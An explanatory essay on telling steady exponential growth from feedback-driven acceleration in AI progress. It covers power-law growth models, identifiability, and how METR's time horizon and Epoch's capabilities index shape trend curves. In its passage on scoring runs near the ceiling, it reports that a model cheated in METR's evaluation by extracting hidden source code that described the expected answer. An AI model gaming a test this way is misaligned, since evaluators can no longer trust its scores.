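# Telling a steady trend from feedback-driven growth using past data

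## Growth on a logarithmic scale, and what feedback does to it

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each unit of time. Money at fixed interest grows this way, and for long stretches so do many populations, economies and measures of technical performance. Some quantities also add to their own growth. Richer economies pay for more research, and AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If this feedback is strong enough, the percentage itself rises and growth becomes faster than exponential. Someone with only a short record, such as a few years of test scores or a few centuries of population estimates, often wants to know which process produced it, because the two lead to very different futures.

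In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this argument but disputes that an explosion is certain. One may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some scarce input holds the process back. The two positions differ on how strong the feedback is, and the main difficulty is estimating that strength from short, noisy records.

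### The log-growth curve

The usual first step is to plot the natural logarithm (ln) of the quantity against time. On this log-growth curve, equal vertical steps represent equal percentage changes, whatever the starting level, and the slope is the growth rate per year, g. Here are three invented series.

| Year | Adds 100 a year | ln | Doubles every year | ln | Doubles, triples, quadruples, quintuples | ln |
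|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.61 | 100 | 4.61 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 200 | 5.30 | 200 | 5.30 | 200 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 300 | 5.70 | 400 | 5.99 | 600 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 400 | 5.99 | 800 | 6.68 | 2,400 | 7.78 |
| 4 | 500 | 6.21 | 1,600 | 7.38 | 12,000 | 9.39 |

The logarithm of the doubling series rises by 0.69 every year, so its log-growth curve is a straight line. The curve for the series that adds 100 a year bends downward, because 100 is a shrinking share of the total. The curve for the last series is convex, meaning it bends upward as its slope rises with time. On ordinary axes the doubling series also curves upward, so an upward curve is evidence of acceleration only on a logarithmic scale. All three series share their first two points, so nobody could tell them apart after one year.

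The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate g. A quantity doubles every year at g = 0.69 and about every 23 years at g = 0.03.

### The power-law growth equation

Feedback means that the level of a quantity affects how fast it grows. The simplest equation with an adjustable amount of feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the quantity, dA/dt is its gain per year, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the level acts on the gain. At r = 0 the level has no effect and A gains the same amount every year. At r = 1 a doubling of A doubles the yearly gain, and at r = 2 it quadruples the gain. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

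g = kA^(r−1)

If r is below 1, g falls as A rises, and the curve bends downward on a logarithmic scale. If r equals 1, g stays at k and the curve is a straight line. If r is above 1, g rises with A and the curve bends upward.

The full path takes one more step. Move everything that contains A to the left, A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting value A₀. For r = 1 the result is ln A = ln A₀ + kt, a straight log-growth curve. For any other r it is

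A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

With r below 1 the right-hand side increases steadily, and A ends up rising as a power of time (the square of time when r = 1/2), which every exponential eventually overtakes. With r above 1 the term (1−r)kt is negative. The right-hand side then shrinks to zero at a finite date, and since the left-hand side is now 1 divided by a power of A, A has gone to infinity. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, and the date is the model's singularity. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the singularity comes after

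T = 1 / ((r−1)g₀)

years. The next table sets A₀ = 1 and k = 0.5, so that all three cases begin with the same growth rate.

| Year | A, r = 0.5 | ln A | A, r = 1 | ln A | A, r = 1.5 | ln A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.12 | 4.48 | 1.50 | 16.0 | 2.77 |
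| 3.5 | 3.52 | 1.26 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 64.0 | 4.16 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 7.39 | 2.00 | infinite | infinite |

For r = 1.5, the growth rate rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 1 and 2 after one, two and three years. After the first year, though, the highest and lowest of the three values differ by only about 14 per cent. The date of the singularity is also sensitive to the exponent. With the same starting growth rate, lowering r from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the singularity from year 4 to year 20.

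*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same contrast with a toy model that moves in discrete steps. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The papers let AI researchers run more efficiently, and the first two double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first six and four researchers need four and a half months for the next eighteen, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers and a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the model completes infinitely many doublings within eight months of the start.

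Research gets harder in both versions. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress slows if the papers needed per doubling grow by more than a factor of two and speeds up if they grow by less. In the power-law equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so r is about 0.42 in the fizzle and about 1.42 in the acceleration. In the original, Eth and Davidson use r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The threshold is 1 in their notation too, but other values do not carry over.

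A singularity is a feature of the equation, not a forecast that anything will become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects the modelled quantity to reach infinity. People who use the models expect the equation to stop matching reality before T, much as exponential growth in a population stops when food or space runs short. A hyperbola can still describe a large part of the growth well.

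### Where the exponent comes from

For research, growth economists have an account of what lies behind r. In a family of models from around 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. A growing population would then supply ever more researchers, and income per head should have grown faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, and proposed a research equation that economists still use. In Ord's notation it reads

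dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology or the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the discoveries takes four times as many researchers. The positive exponent β represents "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make a researcher more productive, but less than proportionally. If β is above 1, they make the next discovery harder to reach in absolute terms.

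With a fixed number of researchers this is the power-law equation with r = 1 − β, which is below 1, so the log-growth curve bends down. Steady growth needs a growing workforce. Divide the equation by A to get g = δL^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate, so if L grows at a rate n, then λn = βg and

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a research workforce growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 8 per cent a year, which is a straight line on the log scale. The line stays straight because L, the research workforce, keeps growing at the same rate. L is an exogenous input here, meaning that the model takes its growth as given. If the workforce stopped growing, the line would start to flatten. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives the same result for λ = 1, writing φ where the equation above has 1 − β. He concedes that without empirical estimates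 of the exponents, nobody can say which class of growth model best describes the long run.

The arithmetic changes once the researchers are made of the technology that they improve. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people can, and let C be the computing power that runs them. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

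dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the power-law equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a fixed human workforce gives r = 0.5, the sagging curve in the second table, while AI labour on fixed hardware gives r = 1.5, the curve that blows up in year 4. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. AI labour does not guarantee growth that blows up. At β = 1.5, with λ still 1, it raises the exponent from −0.5 to 0.5, and progress still slows.

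Ord traces the substitution back to Ray Solomonoff, who applied it to the improvement of computer chips in 1985. He points out that it assumes all the labour is AI labour and that it treats A as efficiency. The quantity of research labour at a given level of ability therefore explodes, but the model does not represent systems becoming cleverer. One could add that L = CA leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the likely bottlenecks.

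### Elasticity and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Exponents such as λ and r are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. On logarithmic axes, it is the slope of output against input, and for a power function it equals the exponent. For example, if dA/dt = kA^1.5, 1% more A produces about 1.5% more progress per year. Elasticities are useful because they still make sense when the true relation is not a power law and nobody knows its formula.

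Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration, the condition that matters most for a runaway, as a growth rate that rises with the level of A while exogenous inputs such as human labour and purchased computing power stay fixed. This happens when the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is greater than 1. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so when A rises by one per cent, dA/dt has to rise by more than one per cent for the growth rate to go up. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls as A grows.

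"Total" means that every route from A back to its own growth counts. One multiplies the elasticities along each route, then adds the results. The AI-labour version of Jones's equation has two routes. Existing technology acts directly on the difficulty of research, with elasticity 1 − β. It also acts through labour, because one per cent more efficiency means one per cent more AI labour, which means λ per cent more discoveries. The sum is 1 + λ − β, as before. In their basic model of AI progress, Cunningham and colleagues replace the second route with a longer one, in which better algorithms make systems more capable and more capable systems speed up the discovery of algorithms.

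The evidence on the first route alone points to a value well below 1. They cite estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Their own rough calibration for AI of September 2026, which includes the second route, is also below the threshold, though the feedback appears to be strengthening. They stress how uncertain the inputs are.

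A process that crosses the threshold can later fall back below it, because elasticities can change as A grows. Suppose that training a model involves two computations, each using one unit of compute, and that AI research speeds up only one of them. Cutting that one to a tenth of its original compute reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total only to 1.01. However much that computation improves, overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely in AI.

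### Three questions that run together

If growth follows dA/dt = kA^r with an exponent r above 1, the log-growth curve bends upward, feedback causes the bend, and the bend ends in a singularity. This partly explains why people treat these three claims as one. When growth follows a different equation, some of them can be true without the others.

On a logarithmic scale, a curve can bend upward without any feedback. If a company gains customers only through advertising, and its owner triples the advertising budget every year out of other income, its percentage growth can rise for years even though existing customers attract nobody. Compound interest does involve feedback, since the interest depends on the balance, but its curve is straight. At r = 0.5, the level still adds to growth, but the curve bends down. A straight or downward-bending curve is therefore compatible with feedback, and shows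 at most that feedback and everything else acting on the quantity have not together made percentage growth rise. Even a curve that bends upward forever need not have a singularity, where the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent, continued in the same way, is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but by Ord's calculation it does not reach infinity at any finite date.

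These claims also require different evidence. A good enough record of A can establish a bend. To attribute the bend to feedback, one also has to know how the inputs changed over the same years, or intervene and observe the result. Whether there is a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of A that nobody has yet observed, so any claim about one relies on the assumed equation.

### What data can fix, and what they cannot

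Statisticians call the underlying problem non-identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. A model's parameters can fail to be identifiable in two ways, which call for different remedies.

Structural identifiability concerns perfect data. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for modellers in biology, defines it as the requirement that different parameter values lead to different distributions of the observations. Jones's equation with λ = 1 and a constant workforce does not meet this requirement, because δ and L enter only as the product δL. For example, 100 researchers with a productivity of 0.005 and 50 researchers with a productivity of 0.01 produce the same curve. Even a century of perfect measurements of A would determine only the product, 0.5, and not δ or L separately. The AI-labour version has the same problem with its exponents. On fixed hardware,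 λ and β enter r only through their difference, so λ = 1 with β = 0.5 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.7 with β = 0.2.

Cell biologists face a similar problem. In a growing culture some cells divide while others die, and a count of living cells over time cannot separate the two rates. However, *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) reports that the effective growth rate and the effective ceiling, which combine them, are structurally identifiable. Often a forecaster needs only the combination. If computing power stays fixed, r is enough to project A. The split between λ and β matters when a company doubles its computing power, because the pace then changes by a factor of 2^λ.

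Practical identifiability is whether a parameter can be estimated from the noisy, finite data at hand. Consider logistic (S-shaped) growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year, and the record ends after about nine years, when A is near 100. The last value is 99.0 if the ceiling is 10,000 and 100.0 if it is 1,000,000. K is structurally identifiable because perfect data would distinguish these cases, but measurements with an error of 5 per cent will not. Yet A still has about a hundredfold growth ahead in the first case and ten-thousandfold in the second.

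More data of the right sort can fix this second failure. If the record continued until the higher-ceiling process approached 5,000, the lower-ceiling process would be near 3,300, and the two would be easy to tell apart. Extending the same record cannot fix the first failure, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains. That requires measuring something else or changing the model. For δ and L, this means counting the researchers. For λ and β, it means varying the computing power and recording how the pace of progress responds. The first failure also implies the second, since a parameter that perfect data cannot determine cannot be determined from worse data.

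There is less agreement on how to test for practical identifiability. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that the concept has no universally accepted mathematical definition, and proposes one based on the Fisher information matrix, which summarizes how sharply the fit responds to small changes in the parameters. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues had already argued in *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) that the classical approach based on this matrix has severe shortcomings, and recommended the profile likelihood instead. To compute it, the analyst fixes the parameter of interest at a trial value, refits the others, records how well the model matches the data, and repeats this across a wide range of trial values. The profile likelihood seems the better tool for growth under a distant ceiling, because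 it covers values far from the best estimate. For the record that ends near 100, it would show a poor fit for ceilings just above 100 and an almost equally good fit for every ceiling from the thousands upward. The data would then support a lower bound on K but no upper bound.

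## How the choice of measure bends or straightens the curve

The growth rate, the exponent r and the bend in the log-growth curve all depend on the measure used for A in the equations. Tonnes of steel are an uncontroversial measure, but to measure an AI system's ability, someone has to decide how to turn test results into a number, and that decision can create or remove a bend.

### One set of scores, three curves

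Suppose five AI systems, released one per year, take the same test of 1,000 questions. An analyst could report the number of correct answers, correct answers per wrong answer, or questions per wrong answer. All three rank the systems in the same order.

| Year | Correct answers | ln | Correct per wrong answer | ln | Questions per wrong answer | ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 4.78 | 0.135 | −2.00 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
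| 1 | 269 | 5.59 | 0.368 | −1.00 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 500 | 6.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 731 | 6.59 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 881 | 6.78 | 7.40 | 2.00 | 8.40 | 2.13 |

The growth rate of correct answers falls from about 0.8 a year to 0.2. Correct answers per wrong answer grow at a constant rate of 1 a year, while the growth rate of questions per wrong answer rises from about 0.2 to 0.8. On a log scale, the same answer sheets therefore give a curve that bends down, runs straight or bends up, depending on the measure. Questions per wrong answer equal correct answers per wrong answer plus 1, because the number of questions includes the wrong answer.

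An analyst can do this to any rising series. Write down the new values, in any rising pattern, next to the old ones, and some increasing function f turns the old into the new. Mathematicians call such a function monotone: it preserves the order of the values but not their spacing. If the original series is y, the curvature of the relabelled series over time is

f′(y) · y″ + f″(y) · (y′)²

where one dash marks a first derivative and two dashes a second. The first term carries over the bend of the original series, and the second adds the bend of the relabelling. Since f″ can be positive or negative and as large as the analyst likes, it can cancel or reverse the original bend.

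Some changes of measure neither create nor remove a bend in the log-growth curve. Converting minutes to hours multiplies every value by the same constant, which moves the curve down without changing its shape. Raising every value to a positive power m multiplies the slope by m, so an upward bend remains, although r − 1 is divided by m. If a quantity grows with r = 1.5, its square grows with r = 1.25, and both reach infinity on the same date. But adding a constant, taking a logarithm or exponentiating can create or remove a bend.

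The Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and the autumn, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate rose by slightly more percentage points on the shorter tasks (23 against 22) but by a larger factor on the longer ones (2.7 against 2.0). Which kind improved faster therefore depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or in proportion, and more runs of the same agents would not settle it.

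### Measures with a natural unit

This problem mostly doesn't affect cost, computing power, output or headcount, because their units add up and zero means there is none. Two groups of ten researchers, for example, make twenty researchers. "Twice as many" and growth rates therefore have meanings that don't depend on the analyst's choice of scale.

One still has to decide what to count. Cunningham and colleagues define the algorithmic efficiency of AI as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability, which measures progress in physical units. They report that the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also cover performance on practical tasks and the possibility that gains differ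 with the scale of training. A more demanding target than GPT-2 could give a different growth rate, and perhaps a differently shaped curve.

Ability scores lack such a unit. A pupil who answers 60 questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than one who answers 30, but we can't conclude that she is twice as good. The two measures that dominate the debate on AI progress, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), both use a statistical model to convert scores to a scale.

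### How METR builds the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original work, warns in a note for METR (2026) that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own, and that many people overstate the precision of the estimates.

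The construction starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, and with people to time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. Software engineers attempt a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where too few people succeed or nobody tries, an expert's estimate stands in, which is the case for 29 per cent of the tasks. Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

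p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit gives each system its own h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, equal to h(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

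The result, h, is measured in minutes and hours, which are natural units for time but not necessarily for ability. In the formula, ln h represents ability, and METR's graph plots h on a logarithmic axis against release date.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR moved to the larger set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 from 2025 rose by 55 per cent. This raised GPT-5's horizon from 26 times that of the original GPT-4 (138 minutes against 5.4) to 61 times (214 minutes against 3.5). METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new set enough of an improvement to justify the change in what it measures.

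### How Epoch AI builds the capabilities index

A single benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI systems, stops being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale. Their method is close to item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the ECI. The expected score of system m on benchmark b is

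σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. They used neither release dates nor computing power.

The slopes differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A system needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks.

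The model is structurally non-identifiable, as described in the previous section. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This convention cannot bend the ECI's curve on an ordinary axis, but it can bend the curve of its logarithm, which depends on where the zero lies. For the same reason, "a one per cent rise in the ECI" is meaningless. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration using the rise in research productivity per ECI point.

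The choice of a logistic curve matters more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. A different S-shape could rank the systems in the same order but space them differently.

A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a batch of new coding benchmarks could raise Claude's index scores even if the models stayed the same. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the index.

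### Why one graph is straight and the other sweeps upward

On ordinary axes, the ECI of the leading systems rises in something close to a straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward. The two graphs can look like rival accounts of AI progress, but they mostly show the same trend. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for systems that had both and arrived at

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

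with C on their original scale, before Epoch AI's rescaling. The fit is good but not exact (R² is 0.85). In their data, the capability of the leading systems rose by 0.55 units a year. Put into the formula, this steady gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling about every four months. A straight line in C is an exponential in h.

When Epoch AI launched the rescaled index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. According to iXBT, Epoch AI's measurements have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months if the original relation still held.

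A test for a bend must therefore use the logarithm of the time horizon, or the ECI itself on an ordinary axis. The feedback exponent also depends on the measure. If the ECI rises by a constant amount each year, the power-law equation gives r = 0, meaning no feedback, when A is the ECI, but r = 1 when A is the time horizon. Benchmark scores and release dates cannot show which measure is "really" the level of ability. Choosing between them for a feedback model would require knowing which is proportional to something that drives research, such as the amount of useful work done.

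A change of slope on the ECI is easier to interpret than its level, but interpreting it still assumes that the index's points are equally spaced. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's version. The two figures cover different periods, and the internal version may not use the same data, so the gap is weak evidence of a speed-up. Scores for individual systems are also uncertain. In a table by Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way, which is more than two months of progress at the usual pace.

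### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans is the same increase in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

Their baseline is a variant of METR's method in which all systems share one slope β. They chose it because it predicts unseen results better than METR's standard version on nearly every score. Their first alternative replaces the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and requires only that the curve rise. Their second, an item-response model, gives every task its own hidden difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows for similarities between tasks of the same family.

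The second model also accounts for repeated runs not being independent. If they were independent, the baseline's probabilities imply that about 60 per cent of the sets of runs by one system on one task would have been all passes or all fails, but 83 per cent were. Eight runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than eight independent trials would.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been predicted. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both alternatives did better than the baseline on all twelve. Most of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the improvement is too small to distinguish from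 chance. The fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the alternatives hardly change the recent part of the record.

The spline shows that difficulty for AI systems rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

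If difficulty rises unevenly with task length, the curve can bend with no change in the pace of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by one unit a year, and that a system needs half a unit to get from 3 to 30 minutes but two units to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The first tenfold increase takes six months and the second takes two years. On a log scale, the curve of the true time horizon would turn sharply upward as systems reached 3-minute tasks and level off after they passed 30 minutes. An observer with data only up to 30 minutes could mistake the shape of the task set for a feedback loop.

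METR's published curve is less exposed to this than one might expect. Its logistic model smooths over the flat stretch because it assumes a straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and uses a system's results on all tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after a simple rescaling, METR's horizons almost exactly match the abilities in their own second model (R² = 0.996), but match that model's time horizons less closely. The published graph may therefore be a graph of ability with human times written on the axis. A bend in it would still be a bend in ability on this set of tasks, as the item-response model measures it. The time labels are less trustworthy, because a doubling of the true horizon between 2 and 30 minutes represents much less progress than a doubling elsewhere.

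Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge the exponential pattern. The pattern is an observation rather than a consequence of the statistical model, because neither their fits nor METR's use release dates. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that human times are well measured. Their doubts are about comparisons between different parts of the curve, and these doubts matter more for a claim of acceleration than for a claim of rapid growth. They see no reason to expect the straight relation to continue for tasks longer than those in the current set. Another flat stretch, for example at a week, would make progress appear to take off, and a steep one would make it appear to stall.

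### Measuring near the ceiling

Long tasks are already scarce. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry of METR, 2026) reports that no task exceeds 30 hours. A system that passes most of the set leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the rest of the curve depends on the shape assumed for it.

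On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had steepened the trend. The procedure had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to lower the 50 per cent horizon of weak systems and raise that of strong ones. The correction cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less.

Barry then varied other choices, concentrating on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the system with the longest horizon at the time.

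| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Allowance for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is odd because better results produce a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which pushes its halfway point further out. Without those failures, the curve steepens and the halfway point moves back.

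Barry calls the allowance for noise very uncertain, and most of his alternatives stay within METR's published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. He thinks task selection is a larger source of error than any choice of method. Still, most of his changes lower the latest horizons and barely change older ones, and the last few points strongly affect whether a curve appears to bend upward. If horizons double every four months, the 40 per cent cut in the last row equals about three months of progress.

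How analysts score individual runs can matter as much. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An analyst can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. METR reports that the resulting time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts. A trend line ending with this system would also depend on that choice.

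METR has since changed its tests. METR (2026) used five tasks for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but the systems are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

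Most of the long records come from tasks that a program can grade automatically, and a speed-up on those tasks does not necessarily extend to other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which found that progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. The 1.9 figure is also a ratio of two slopes, so it assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress, whether near the top or lower down.

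Records of everyday work are not limited to tasks that are easy to mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of research task its agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's curve imply. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they handed over harder ones, the success rate would understate the agents' gain in ability.

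## Testing whether the log curve bends, and how much data that takes

Once the measure is fixed, we need to test whether its log-growth curve bends more than it would by chance. Noise makes almost any short record look slightly curved, even when the underlying growth is perfectly steady.

### The quadratic test

The simplest test adds a squared term to the straight line:

ln A = a + bt + ct² + error

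The growth rate in this model is b + 2ct, so it changes by 2cL over a record of length L. If c is positive, the log curve bends upward. The test divides the estimate of c by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to noise. A ratio above about 2 counts as evidence of a bend.

For n points at equal intervals d, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error has an exact formula. Number the points by their distance u from the middle of the record, so that t = du. A constant and a straight line can imitate part of u². The part that they cannot imitate is w = u² − (n²−1)/12, where the subtracted number is the average of u². In least squares, the coefficient of w has variance σ² divided by the sum of w², and that sum is n(n²−1)(n²−4)/180. Since t² is d² times u², converting to years divides the variance by d⁴:

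Var(c) = 180σ² / [d⁴ n(n²−1)(n²−4)]

For large n, the product in the brackets is close to n⁵, and n is close to L/d. The variance is then about 180σ²d/L⁵, so at a fixed sampling rate the standard error of c falls as L^(−5/2). Doubling the length of the record therefore makes the estimate of the bend about 5.7 times as precise. Getting the same improvement without a longer record would take 32 times as many points in the same period.

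Suppose new points arrive a little more often than twice a year and the errors have σ = 0.5, so a typical measurement is off by a factor of about 1.6.

| Points | Length of record | Standard error of c | Standard error of the change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 years | 0.256 | 1.42 a year |
| 14 | 6 years | 0.044 | 0.52 a year |
| 28 | 12.5 years | 0.008 | 0.19 a year |

In the middle row, fourteen points cover six years. If growth averages 1.2 a year, a doubling about every seven months, it must rise by 1.04 over that period, from roughly 0.7 to 1.7 a year, for the change to reach two standard errors. The doubling time would have to fall from a year to five months. With so few points, the proper threshold is 2.2 standard errors, so the rise would have to be slightly larger.

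### Power and correlated errors

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real change. If growth truly rose by 1.04, the estimate would exceed the threshold of two standard errors in only about half of such records. For the test to detect a bend four times out of five, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example, growth would have to quadruple, from 0.46 to 1.94 a year. Finding no bend in a record of this size is weak evidence against moderate acceleration.

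The formula also assumes that each error is independent of its neighbours. If adjacent errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the calculated one in a long record and somewhat less in a short one, so an analyst who ignores the correlation will too often find a bend where there is none.

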